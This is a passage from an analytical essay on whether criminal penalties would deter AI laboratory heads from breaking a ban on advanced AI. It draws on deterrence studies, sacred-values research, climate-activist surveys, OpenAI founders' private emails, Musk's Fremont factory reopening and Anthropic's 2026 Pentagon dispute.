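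A laboratory head who considers a ban on advanced AI foolish would have only a weak moral objection to breaking it, so these results suggest that the threat of prison could influence him. But a mission-driven leader may also think he has a duty to finish his system before a rival does, whereas few people think they have a duty to fix prices. That sense of duty may make him much harder to deter than someone who merely sees little wrong with an offence. The experiment does not show how much harder, because it measured only how wrong people thought an offence was.

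The 1996 respondents were also more willing to offend when the crime would give the company an edge over foreign competitors. They were considering ordinary business, where no rival was going to decide humanity's future. If foreign competition makes even price-fixing more tempting, the temptation is probably stronger in an AI race, including for executives motivated by profit.

*Why Managers Fail to Do the Right Thing* (Smith, Simpson and Huang, 2007), a study of American managers, found no direct effect from the threat of legal action. The threat seemed to work indirectly, by changing how wrong an act seemed to managers and what other consequences they expected from it. This fits the idea that criminal law works partly by condemning conduct, but condemnation would have less effect on a leader who has already decided that the legislators are mistaken.

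All these experiments measure intentions. Respondents risk nothing by answering, and many want to look honest. Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues cite research that found a reasonable correlation between what people say they will do and what they do, but acknowledge that the question is not settled. An executive who wouldn't admit to a researcher that he might break a law could still break it when a competitor is six months ahead.

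### Punishing the person or the company

Legislators can threaten to punish the executive, the company or both. Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues report that managers in earlier vignette research expected legal penalties to be especially damaging when the authorities went after individuals. This supports the common view that a company can treat a fine as a business expense, while executives must serve their prison terms themselves.

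By contrast, the pooled studies reviewed by Simpson, Rorie and colleagues weakly suggest that punishing companies deters financial crime more than punishing individuals does. Punitive sanctions were associated with less financial crime among companies but more among individuals. These comparisons relied on a handful of studies, and the result for individuals did not recur when the reviewers used their other way of measuring effects.

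It can be hard to decide whom to punish for a company's crime. Braithwaite and Geis describe how each employee of a large company can give a different account of its policy and claim to have followed someone else's instructions. A company can also decide in advance who will take the blame. In his research on the drug industry, Braithwaite interviewed two American executives who each had the job title "vice-president responsible for going to jail". If an AI company appointed someone like that, its chief executive would have little reason to fear prison. The British draft is meant to prevent this by making anyone partly responsible for an offence liable for it.

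In *The Effect of Sanction Target on Managers' Compliance with Regulations*, Huo and Sooy tested whether managers' compliance depends on who is fined. They put 369 people from a Canadian business school's participant pool into groups of three, each with a manager, a coworker and an investor. The rules required the manager to pay the investor all of the firm's profit, but the manager could instead pay 80% or nothing. Only a manager who paid nothing risked a fine, with a 50% chance of an audit. In some groups only the manager paid the fine, and in others the coworker had to pay the same amount as well.

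| Manager's choice | Fine on manager only | Fine on manager and coworker |
|---|---|---|
| Pays everything, as the rules require | 23.5% | 9.1% |
| Pays 80%, just enough to avoid a fine | 47.1% | 70.9% |
| Pays nothing | 29.4% | 20.0% |

Threatening the coworker made managers much less likely to obey the rule in full and more likely to do the minimum. The researchers think managers who paid 80% could tell themselves they were protecting a colleague, which distracted them from what they were taking from the investor. The difference in outright violations was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that either target is better at deterring such violations.

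Most managers also avoided the fine even when paying nothing would have earned them more on average. Keeping the whole profit was worth 56,250 units after costs. Even the larger fine was only 75,000 units, which averaged 37,500 because the chance of an audit was 50%. Becker's formula predicts that people indifferent to risk would offend under these conditions, so caution and conscience evidently restrained many managers.

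An AI company under a similar threat might keep each training run just below the legal limit while looking for other ways to make its systems more powerful. Its head could tell himself he was saving his employees' jobs. But the comparison is loose because the participants were 19 or 20 years old on average, the penalty was a fine, and the whole profit was worth five Canadian dollars.

Executives who break the law risk losing their jobs as well as going to prison. Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues cite a study of 788 American companies that misreported their finances between 1978 and 2006, in which 93% of the executives whom the authorities held responsible lost their jobs. Losing the job is a serious threat to a hired manager, but a founder who controls his company's board has less reason to worry about it, unless the law bars him from running the company.

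Recent legal scholarship favours punishing both companies and the individuals responsible. Arlen and Kornhauser (2023), in *Battle for Our Souls*, argue from psychology that people care about others as well as themselves and that the law deters partly by expressing condemnation. Braithwaite (2022), in *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment*, argues for holding all responsible parties to account, including executives, auditors and other companies involved, while punishing no more than necessary. Both articles are mainly theoretical. They give legislators good reasons to combine corporate and individual liability, but they do not measure how much crime this would prevent.

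### Heads of for-profit and nonprofit organizations

If the desire for profit makes people easier to deter, threats should work better on the head of a business than on the head of a charity. Braithwaite and Toni Makkai tested this in Australian nursing homes, where scandals over neglected residents had led the government to introduce 31 standards of care in 1987. The homes suited a study of deterrence because one person, the director of nursing, usually ran each home, with few managers between the director and about 40 employees. About a third of the homes were nonprofit, and churches ran most of those.

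For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991), Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed 410 nursing home directors. They asked how likely the authorities were to discover serious breaches of the standards, how likely each penalty was to follow, and how much it would hurt the home. They multiplied each director's answers to get an expected punishment, much as in Becker's formula, and compared it with the inspectors' ratings of the home.

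Directors who expected more punishment did not run homes that complied better. Low perceived risk does not explain this. On average, directors estimated a 76% chance that the federal government would discover the breaches and a 42% chance that it would then cut off all funding, or about a one-in-three chance of both. The researchers thought these estimates were unrealistically high.

To check whether the theory held in narrower cases, the study looked separately at directors who had thought about the penalties, at those who cared little about the standards, and at standards that were cheap or expensive to meet. In one set of 174 tests, only five showed a significant deterrent effect, when about nine would be expected by chance. The one fairly regular exception was that homes complied slightly better when their directors thought the state government was likely to discover breaches. In this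 study too, detection mattered more than the severity of the penalty.

The threat of prison made no measurable difference either. Braithwaite and Makkai asked directors how bad a one-year jail sentence for the home's owner would be, and their answers did not predict compliance, even among the 64 directors who owned all or part of their homes. This is a weak test of a serious prison threat, because no court had ever jailed anyone for breaching the standards of care. It may still be a fair guide to the first years of an AI law, when executives would know of a long maximum sentence but would never have seen anyone serve it.

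A single round of interviews cannot easily separate cause from effect, since a director who has got away with breaches may come to think that detection is unlikely. *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994) therefore used panel data, which follow the same subjects over time. It again found some support for the idea that a higher likelihood of detection deters breaches. Threats worked no better on the heads of for-profit homes than on the heads of nonprofit ones, or on owners than on employees.

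This weakens the idea that prison deters people who want profit but not people with a mission. Threats had little effect on either group, so the study suggests that profit-motivated leaders may be harder to deter than is usually assumed, not that mission-driven leaders are easy to deter.

A nonprofit home is also an imperfect stand-in for an AI laboratory with a mission. Its director may have worked there for the salary, and the director of a for-profit home may have cared deeply about the residents. The main penalty was a loss of funding, which would have hurt a church's mission as much as an owner's profits. Most importantly, the standards required good care, which the churches wanted to provide anyway, and nonprofit homes did comply better on average. A ban on superintelligence would forbid what some laboratory heads most want to do, so evidence from nursing homes can't show how people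 with a mission respond to a threat when the law obstructs that mission.

Temperament made more difference than the type of organization. Makkai and Braithwaite found that threats improved compliance among less emotional directors but worsened it among more emotional ones. Some political offenders show a similar backlash. If this holds for AI executives, a calm idealist could be easier to deter than a hot-tempered businessman. This finding is tentative, because emotionality had made no difference in the 1991 analysis, and researchers who test many possible influences will sometimes find one by chance. In *Minimally Sufficient Deterrence* (2018), Braithwaite warned of dangers in relying on deterrence too heavily or too little.

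Makkai and Braithwaite thought it would be folly for regulators to do without threats, and used their interviews with directors to explain why. But directors who felt guilty about breaches later ran homes that complied better, and guilt was a better predictor of compliance than fear of punishment. Guilt would help enforce a ban on advanced AI only among leaders who think it wrong to break the ban. A leader who is convinced that a worse rival will win if he stops may feel guiltier about obeying the ban than about breaking it.

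## Prison threats and people who break the law for a cause

A laboratory head who feels guiltier about obeying a ban than about breaking it has something in common with people who block roads for the climate or plant bombs for a united Ireland. When governments have got tougher on such people, offending has sometimes fallen and sometimes changed little. In other cases, the threat or use of punishment appears to have increased offending. These responses may differ partly because commitment to a cause comes in at least two forms.

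### Calculating for a cause and refusing to trade

Some committed offenders want a particular result for the world and compare ways of getting it, counting their own imprisonment as a drawback. Others hold a sacred value, which they refuse to give up for any amount of money or comfort. People of either kind may sacrifice everything for the cause, so it is hard to tell them apart until the penalties or rewards change.

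*Psychology out of the Laboratory* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2011) describes an interview with Farhin, an Indonesian militant who had fought in Afghanistan and helped bomb the Philippine ambassador's residence. Atran asked him whether a martyr who kills a hundred enemies deserves more than one who kills ten. Farhin replied that numbers don't matter if the martyr's intention is pure. Atran asked what he would do if a rich relative offered the cause a lot of money to cancel or postpone a suicide attack. Farhin said he would throw the money in the man's face. A militant who weighed consequences would have ranked the martyr who killed a hundred higher, and would at least have asked how much money the relative was offering.

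A longer sentence can change a calculating leader's mind, but only within a certain range. Take the leader from the earlier example who divides his expected gain by ten to allow for error, which leaves 0.1 units. A 20-year sentence counts as 1 unit of pain, and suppose a 10-year sentence counts as half a unit. With a 0.15 chance of conviction, the expected pain is 0.075 units for ten years, so he goes ahead, and 0.15 units for twenty, so he stops. If he skips the discount and expects a full unit of gain, neither sentence deters him.

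A leader with a sacred value does not make this calculation. The extra ten years in prison would have no effect on him at best, and at worst would make him more determined to break the law, because he would see them as an attempt to make him trade away something he holds sacred. A sacred value could also lead him to obey the law. A leader who would never risk human extinction, whatever the reward, would refuse to start a dangerous training run even without the threat of prison.

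### Offers and threats against a sacred value

The best-known evidence that people with sacred values react in this contrary way comes from the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. For *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, and asked each to react to a hypothetical peace deal that required a painful compromise. Settlers, for example, read that Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank.

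A third of the participants saw only the compromise. Another third saw the same deal with a benefit added, such as $1 billion a year to Israel for 100 years. The rest saw a deal in which the other side also gave up something it held sacred, such as the Palestinian refugees' claim to return to their former homes in Israel.

The researchers classed people as absolutists, meaning they held a sacred value, if they rejected any trade over the issue, no matter how much it would benefit their people. Absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and more than 80% of the refugees. The added benefit softened opposition among the other participants, as an economist would expect, but increased both anger and support for violent resistance among absolutists. A symbolic sacrifice by the other side had the opposite effect on absolutists, roughly halving the odds of intense anger and disgust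 among the students in that group.

Earlier researchers had suspected that many such values are only "pseudosacred", because people who call something priceless often compromise when offered enough. Ginges and colleagues chose a real dispute partly to answer this objection. But the deals were still hypothetical, so settlers lost no money by rejecting a billion dollars a year.

A bigger difficulty in applying this research to a law that relies on prison is that most experiments of this kind test inducements rather than threats. Someone who rejects a bribe is no worse off than before, whereas a prisoner loses years of his life whether or not he agrees to the exchange. A person who is insulted by a bribe could therefore still be afraid of prison.

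*Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) came closer by testing a threat. The researchers recruited 1,418 Iranians online and asked how they felt about stopping the development of nuclear energy. The 14% who said this shouldn't happen "no matter how great the benefits are" counted as holding a sacred value. All participants then read about a deal in which both Iran and Israel would give up nuclear energy. Some also read that Iran would receive $40 billion, and others that the United Nations would impose more sanctions if Iran refused.

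People who didn't hold the sacred value reacted much the same to all three versions of the deal. Those who held it approved less of the deal when it came with money or a threat, and expected it to make Iranians angrier. The paper presented this as the first demonstration that threats, as well as rewards, can backfire.

The experiment is weak evidence that threatening people with prison provokes a backlash. Reactions to the money and to the threat did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined the two groups, and their main result does not isolate the effect of the threat. The drop in approval was significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that approval could not rise. A parallel experiment about nuclear weapons, with 579 people, found no such reaction, although 13% of them held the weapons program sacred. The threat was also of sanctions against a whole country,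 and many people who would defy a foreign power for their country would be more hesitant to risk prison themselves.

The Iranian study suggests that AI could become a sacred value. Nuclear energy is a modern technology with no ancient holy sites, yet some Iranians had come to see it as something they would not trade for any benefit. The head of an AI laboratory could come to see building transformative AI the same way. Nobody has put these questions to laboratory heads, so the number who do is unknown. Even in a bitter national dispute, only about one Iranian in seven refused every trade, and leaders who discuss AI in terms of percentages and expected benefits sound more like people weighing gains and losses.

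### Climate activists who had been punished

British members of Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group known for blocking roads, risk prison. Since 2022, a peaceful protester convicted of causing a public nuisance can be jailed for up to ten years. Davies-Rommetveit, Douch and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions*, surveyed subscribers to the group's mailing list in the winter of 2024–25. The 1,375 people in the final sample reported which of four punishments (surveillance, arrest, fines and jail) they had experienced as climate protesters, how likely they thought protesters were to face each one, and how the justice system's treatment of protesters made them feel. They also rated, on a five-point scale, their willingness to take part in seven kinds of rule-breaking protest, including one likely to lead to serious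 jail time.

Activists who had experienced more kinds of punishment were more willing to break the rules. Each additional kind was associated with about a third of a point more willingness, after controlling for environmental concern, involvement in the group and belief in protest. A tiny part of this link ran through fear, since people who had been punished more were slightly less afraid, and less fearful people were more willing. This indirect link was an estimated 0.02 at most, compared with roughly 0.3 for the direct link.

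Expected punishment had no direct association with willingness to break the rules. Activists who expected harsher treatment felt more anger and contempt, which went with greater willingness, but also more fear, which went with less. The combined effect of anger and contempt was slightly larger than that of fear, but all the effects were small. Anger might also help explain why threats worsened compliance among the more emotional nursing home directors whom Makkai and Braithwaite studied.

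The finding about expected punishment matters more for an AI ban, because no laboratory head has been to prison for building AI. Some activists lose their fear of the police after an arrest, but this is evidence only about specific deterrence, which is the effect of punishment on the person punished.

The link with past punishment is also weak evidence that punishment makes people bolder, because the researchers surveyed everyone only once. Police arrest people who block roads, and someone who has blocked a road is probably more willing than most to do it again. The researchers controlled for how much each person had taken part in the group's activities, but a person can go to every lawful march without breaking a rule. They acknowledge that the causation may be reversed, with people who already intend to break the law describing the authorities as contemptible to justify themselves.

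The survey could also have missed much of any deterrent effect. Fewer than 1% of the 160,103 subscribers whom Extinction Rebellion invited were in the sample, and people frightened away from activism by the new laws may already have left the mailing list. Respondents reported their intentions, and it is easier to say that one would go to jail than to go. Although 34% said they had been under surveillance, only 1%, or about 14 people, had been to jail, so few knew what it was like.

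Respondents had a median age of 63, and many had retired. Davies-Rommetveit and colleagues suggest that older activists may have less to lose in work, money and status. A laboratory head has a lot to lose, so he is more like the younger activists in this respect. But the link between past punishment and willingness to break the rules was just as stable among younger activists as among older ones.

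Experiments can separate cause from effect more clearly than surveys can. In *A fight against all odds*, Dono, Ayanian and Tausch showed 443 British residents made-up news articles that varied how harshly the authorities were cracking down on climate protest. Reading about a harsher crackdown did not directly change people's willingness to protest, lawfully or otherwise. It did increase their moral outrage, and people who were more outraged were more willing to protest. The participants were ordinary residents, most of whom would probably never block a road, so the experiment provides little evidence about the most committed protesters. As in the survey, a threat could make people angry without clearly making them more or less likely to act.

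The behavior of climate groups since the crackdown fits either view. Extinction Rebellion suspended its disruptive protests at the end of 2022, and Just Stop Oil, a more confrontational group, later disbanded. Other activists turned to secret sabotage of oil and gas companies, partly to avoid punishment. Similarly, a longer sentence could give a laboratory head who has already decided to break the law a reason to spend more on hiding the training run, which would make detection less likely.

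### What followed when governments got tougher

Studies of actual attacks don't have to rely on people's stated intentions. In *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland*, LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009) examined six major British measures against republican violence between 1969 and 1992. They used a hazard model, which estimates how the risk of another attack changes after a given event. The risk rose after three of the measures and fell after one, while the other two seemed to have no effect.

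According to a summary from the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, three measures preceded more attacks. One was internment, the detention of nearly 2,000 suspects. Another was a policy of treating jailed terrorists as ordinary criminals instead of political prisoners and making the local police responsible for security. The third was the killing of three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) in Gibraltar. Only Operation Motorman, a surge of more than 30,000 troops, preceded fewer attacks.

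None of these measures simply lengthened the sentence for a defined crime. Internment held people without trial, and the threat of prison loses its force if people can be locked up even when they obey the law. The Gibraltar shootings bypassed the courts. Operation Motorman may have worked largely by incapacitation, since the soldiers in the streets made it harder to plant bombs. Its nearest equivalent for AI would be a large force of inspectors inside data centres. Governments also tend to act when violence is already getting worse, so some of the later attacks might have happened anyway.

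American laws against radical environmental and animal rights groups resemble the AI bills more closely because they threatened punishment by ordinary courts. In *Counterterrorism and Radical Eco-Groups*, Carson (2014) used the same kind of model on 1,068 illegal incidents to test whether the risk of another incident changed after Congress passed four laws.

| Law | Risk of any further incident | Other changes |
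|---|---|---|
| Clause against tree spiking in the Anti-Drug Abuse Act | 11% lower | Higher risk of terrorist, property-damage and animal-related attacks |
| Animal Enterprise Protection Act | No significant change | None |
| Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act | No significant change | None |
| Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act | 47% lower | Risk of property damage 42% lower; risk of incidents purely about animals 52% lower |

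The last result is the best evidence here that a tougher criminal law can deter people who act for a cause. However, the law took effect in late 2006, about a year after the FBI began arresting a major cell of environmental arsonists. Those arrests may have caused some of the drop by removing active offenders or making punishment seem more certain. The tree-spiking clause seems to have led some offenders to commit other crimes instead. An AI law that banned only large training runs could similarly encourage laboratories to look for dangerous methods that need less computing.

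Pridemore and Freilich (2007), in *The Impact of State Laws Protecting Abortion Clinics and Reproductive Rights*, found that US state laws protecting clinics neither deterred crimes against abortion providers nor provoked more of them. *The Utility of Deterrence-Based Sanctions in the Prevention of Violence*, a thesis, instead found more anti-abortion harassment and vandalism in states that had outlawed such minor offences. It also found more anti-abortion crime, both minor and serious, after the FACE Act, a federal law protecting clinics.

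The finding on the FACE Act does not fit a pattern in which harsh military action causes backlash and ordinary criminal law does not. Across these cases, some tougher measures preceded more offending, some preceded less, and others made no measurable difference. A legislator has no good reason to assume that a 20-year sentence would either provoke AI executives into breaking the law or deter them from it.

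### Threatening the goal

Trager and Zagorcheva argue that when a government's opponents do not fear prison, it can threaten their goal instead. The one-in-three threshold worked out earlier rests on this idea. They add that strong commitment can help the government, because people who care intensely about a goal are reluctant to take even small risks with it. For the threat to work, the government must hold something the goal depends on and be able to take it away.

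Trager and Zagorcheva's main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist group in the southern Philippines. The American and Philippine governments accommodated some of the group's political aims, then made this conditional on its refusing to work with al-Qaida and al-Qaida's regional ally. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that a concession gives a government leverage only if the government can withdraw it. Releasing prisoners usually gives no such leverage, because the government would have to catch them again. By this reasoning, a charter that regulators could revoke would give the head of a laboratory more reason to obey than a one-time payment for shutting down a project.

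Trager and Zagorcheva also describe Israel's failure to break Hezbollah by force in 1996. Israeli bombardment drove 400,000 Lebanese from their homes, but rockets kept landing in northern Israel. The two sides then agreed that Hezbollah would not attack targets inside Israel and that Israel would not attack Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva judged the agreement generally successful in 2005, but it collapsed the following summer, when a Hezbollah raid across the border led to a full war.

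The approach has two weaknesses that matter for AI. It cannot work on someone whose aims are incompatible with any outcome the government could accept, such as a leader who wants only to build superintelligence himself. A committed group may also appear to obey while it gathers strength. For example, a laboratory that stopped training but kept buying chips and hiring researchers might look deterred while it was preparing to resume.

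A threat to the goal itself might also influence people who hold it sacred. In earlier experiments that Ginges and colleagues cite, people who would not sell a sacred value were still willing to weigh it against another sacred value. A leader who considers humanity's survival sacred might therefore listen to the argument that breaking the ban would endanger it, even if he ignored the threat to his freedom. He might also resent the ban less if his rivals visibly gave up as much as he did. In the Israeli–Palestinian experiments, a symbolic sacrifice by the other side reduced people's anger without making them more confident that the deal would hold, so reassurance apparently does not explain the effect. Nobody has tested either idea using a threat of prison.

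### How closely AI executives resemble these offenders

Heads of AI laboratories are richer and more comfortable than most protesters or guerrillas, so one who weighs the consequences has more reason to fear prison. But comfort doesn't rule out sacrifice. Ginges and colleagues (2011) report that most members and associates of al-Qaeda had been to college, and that engineering and medicine were the most common professions among them. Those men had chosen a life that called for sacrifice, though, while the head of an AI company has chosen one that made him wealthy. His wealth can also weaken the threat of prison, because good lawyers make a conviction less likely.

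The head of an AI laboratory, unlike most protesters, also depends on investors. A few people can block a road at almost no cost, but an advanced training run takes billions of dollars of equipment. Trager and Zagorcheva note that the people who finance terrorism are sometimes less fanatical than those who carry it out, and therefore easier to deter. Funds that invest in AI for the returns are probably easier to deter too. If they withdraw, the laboratory head may be unable to commit the offence, however strongly he believes in it. Deterring investors would be less effective if he could pay for the project himself.

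Backlash grows when people think a punishment is unjust, so it depends partly on public opinion. Sprengholz and Meier studied support for the Last Generation, an unpopular German climate group, among 1,132 people. Drawing attention to strict government action did not increase support for the group. Donations were high only among participants who considered the action both strict and inappropriate. The public might feel little sympathy for a billionaire who had secretly broken a law meant to keep them safe. He would get more sympathy if many people thought the law was a mistake or gave a foreign rival the lead.

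Legal alternatives should make deterrence easier too. Some psychologists argue that activists turn to riskier, rule-breaking protest when lawful methods seem hopeless. However, the Extinction Rebellion survey found no link between doubts about whether protest works and willingness to break the rules. The head of an AI laboratory can lobby legislators, challenge the ban in court, build the kinds of AI that remain legal, or move his work to another country. Most of these options would stay open during a temporary pause, but under a permanent, worldwide ban on superintelligence he could only hope to change the law.

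The largest difference between AI executives and people who break the law for a cause may be that the executives have no movement that honours them for going to prison. Republican prisoners in Northern Ireland went on hunger strike to resist being treated as ordinary criminals. Bobby Sands's imprisonment served their cause, as voters elected him to Parliament in 1981 while he was on hunger strike in jail, and thousands of people attended his funeral. *Resistance in Repressive Contexts* reports surveys of protesters in Russia, Ukraine, Hong Kong and Turkey, which found that belief in protest as a way to build a movement mattered more than the prospect of winning political demands. For people who think this way, an arrest that attracts supporters can count as a success.

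The head of a laboratory conducting a secret training run has much less reason than an activist to welcome arrest. It would win him few recruits, because the public doesn't know about the run, and he might lose the project, which achieves nothing unless somebody finishes it. That could change if politicians made AI a matter of national honour, as Iran's leaders did with nuclear energy. If half the country regarded him as a patriot, he might expect prison to make him a hero.

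## What AI leaders want, and how executives have acted under threat of arrest

Talk of saving humanity helps the heads of AI laboratories attract recruits and investors, so their speeches are weaker evidence of their motives than what they wrote in private. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, later sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over its move away from being purely a nonprofit. The case made public old emails and the private journal of Greg Brockman, another co-founder.

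### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

OpenAI's founders were particularly afraid of Google. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* begins in May 2015, when Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if it won.

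This is the reasoning of a leader who would break a ban because a worse rival would build the system anyway. But Altman was asking Musk for support, which gave him a reason to stress the danger from Google. He also assured Musk that the project would comply with and "aggressively support" all regulation. That promise was easy to make in 2015, when there was hardly any AI regulation.

In his first email, Altman suggested that the technology should belong to the world through a nonprofit, and that the people building it should get "startup-like compensation" if it worked. In December 2015 he heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's new staff. He told Musk he thought the staff were all motivated by the mission, but in the same message he proposed raising their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman later described adding $100,000 to each founding salary and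 asking the recipients to promise to ignore other offers. Altman evidently didn't want to rely on the mission alone, though this doesn't prove that the mission was insincere.

By September 2017 the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, and Musk wanted initial control of it. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, emailed Musk and Altman, telling Musk that the proposed structure could give him absolute control of artificial general intelligence. They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an AI dictatorship, so they saw no sense in giving Musk the chance to create one himself.

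They asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether building AI was truly his main motivation. They wrote that his stated reasons had changed and that they didn't understand what was driving him. They also admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their own decisions.

Brockman and Sutskever had worked with Altman for almost two years, in a small organization, on a project they all considered historic. If they could not tell how much the mission motivated him, legislators are unlikely to find out from his speeches.

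Brockman's journal is even better evidence, because he was not trying to persuade anyone. In an entry that Fortune (2026) dates to September 2017, he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. He also thought accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Yet two months later he wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it into a company without him. He also worried it would be a lie to say they were committed to the nonprofit if they converted it three months later.

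Musk's lawyers quoted the journal to show that the founders had deceived him. OpenAI published longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) and replied that nobody had lied to Musk and that he had agreed OpenAI needed a for-profit arm. Whoever is right, Brockman wanted to be very rich and also worried about behaving dishonestly. Someone with both feelings could be influenced by the threat of prison and by the condemnation that comes with a criminal law.

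OpenAI's account of Musk's motives deserves more caution, since he was suing the company and competing with it. According to OpenAI, he said he wanted $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars, needed full control, and talked about his children controlling the future AI. His email of September 2017 is more moderate, asking for "unequivocal" control only at first and for about 25% of the votes on a later, larger board.

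Brockman's notes from that November also contain a question about Musk's sincerity, though it is unclear whether Brockman or Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, raised it. If Musk really thought that AI would arrive first and change everything, why would he not risk the money he was saving for Mars? According to the same notes, Musk complained that he had supplied 70% of OpenAI's cash contributions, far more than the other donors, but he had not given up his plans for Mars. A leader who won't give up Mars for AI might not give up 20 years of freedom for it either, although people can value money and liberty very differently.

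In January 2018 Brockman also told Musk that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. A leader who kept to that view would sometimes stop without any threat of prison. But Brockman made these points under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's biggest tool, so even in private the founders' principles were partly a way of winning support.

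### What the leaders say in public

In their public statements of 2025 and 2026, AI leaders still talk about the mission and about rivals, but much less about getting rich. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in July 2025 that he wanted to give everyone a personal superintelligence, whereas others in the industry, he said, wanted to direct it centrally towards automating work. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, a laboratory he founded in 2021 with other former OpenAI leaders. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that he believed deeply in the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries. Some leaders have also said they would accept limits on their work if their rivals did.

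Giving up revenue is more convincing evidence of what a company's leaders want than their statements are. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The figure is the company's own, and the decision probably also pleased the American government, which was a customer. Still, a company that cared only about its next quarterly results probably would not have done it.

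Giving up company revenue is a much smaller sacrifice than going to prison. The undeterrable leader in the earlier example would accept a certain 20 years in prison to raise his chance of winning by one percentage point. What the OpenAI founders wrote about shares, titles and board seats falls far short of showing that any of them would do the same. A leader can fully believe his mission statement and still prefer to fight a ban by lawful means. Cases in which executives have defied an authority or risked punishment are better evidence, if they had reason to fear the punishment.

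### Musk and the Fremont factory

In March 2020, Alameda County, California, ordered most workplaces to close to slow the spread of Covid-19. Tesla, which Musk runs, closed its car factory in Fremont a week late, after a public dispute involving the county sheriff. On May 9, the company sued the county. Two days later, Musk announced that production had restarted. He said he would be on the line with everyone else and, Time reported, asked that only he be arrested if anyone was.

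Breaking the order was a misdemeanour under California law, punishable by up to 90 days in jail. If Musk thought he had a one-in-ten chance of serving the full term, his expected punishment was nine days. Even one in ten was probably too high. Scott Haggerty, the county supervisor for the district, said it would be a sad day if police walked into Tesla and arrested Musk, and health officials said they hoped the company would comply without further enforcement. Musk had also recently won a defamation case and faced only mild consequences from a dispute with the financial regulator. Time wrote that these results seemed to have emboldened him.

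He also had bargaining power, because about 10,000 people worked at the factory and he was threatening to move Tesla's headquarters to Nevada or Texas. KQED's *Tesla Reopens, But Battle Between Carmaker and Alameda County Isn't Over* (2020) reported that the company suffered no legal consequences. Governor Gavin Newsom, when asked whether Tesla had received special treatment, praised the "spirit of cooperation" between company and county. Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, called the reopening a terrible precedent because it showed that a business with enough wealth and power could defy orders and get what it wanted.

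Musk had mixed motives. On a call with investors, he had described the closure as a serious risk to Tesla's finances and condemned the health orders as fascist and an attack on constitutional rights. The county and the factory's managers had seemed close to agreeing on a May 18 reopening, so he was willing to risk arrest for about a week of production, or perhaps to make a point.

This is the clearest example of a future AI leader openly inviting arrest, as Musk later founded the laboratory xAI. But an executive who does not fear a small chance of a short jail term may still fear 20 years in prison. Musk also acted in public, unlike a laboratory head hiding a training run, and an arrest could have made him a hero to his supporters. Musk and other executives could still conclude from this case that an AI leader's arrest would be uncertain, because officials who depend on a company can be reluctant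 to arrest the person who runs it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the American military in 2026 involved much larger losses, and the president spoke of criminal consequences. The order of events shows that this was not a case of an AI leader defying the threat of prison, though it is easy to mistake for one.

The Pentagon was using Anthropic's Claude models, including on classified networks, and wanted the company to allow any lawful use of them. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. On February 26, the day before the Pentagon's deadline, Amodei said the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

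By then the Pentagon had threatened to stop using Anthropic's models, to label the company a supply chain risk, and to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. The act lets the government direct private companies in the interest of national defence, and wilfully disobeying an order under its main provisions can bring up to a year in prison. This was the closest thing to a threat of prison that Amodei faced when he refused, but it was remote, because the government would first have had to issue an order and Anthropic would then have had to disobey it. In the same statement, Amodei promised that Anthropic would help the Pentagon move smoothly to another supplier if it dropped the company.

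President Trump mentioned criminal consequences on Friday, the day after the refusal. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that he told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. According to RTÉ, he wrote that Anthropic had better "be helpful during this phase out period" or he would use the full power of the presidency to make it comply, with "major civil and criminal consequences to follow". The threat was thus about helping with the transition, which Amodei had already offered to do.

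Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic replied that no amount of intimidation or punishment from the department would change its position on the two uses, and that it would go to court. The following week, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei offered to supply the models at nominal cost during the transition and apologized for the tone of a leaked internal memo. According to The Decoder, he had written in the memo that the administration was hostile because Anthropic had not donated to Trump or praised him, and because it had supported AI regulation.

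Amodei had offered a smooth transition before Trump threatened anyone, so his cooperation is no evidence that the threat worked, even though the softer tone and the cheap models could look like deterrence. His refusal to drop the two exceptions does not show that such a threat fails either, because Trump did not threaten criminal consequences for keeping them.

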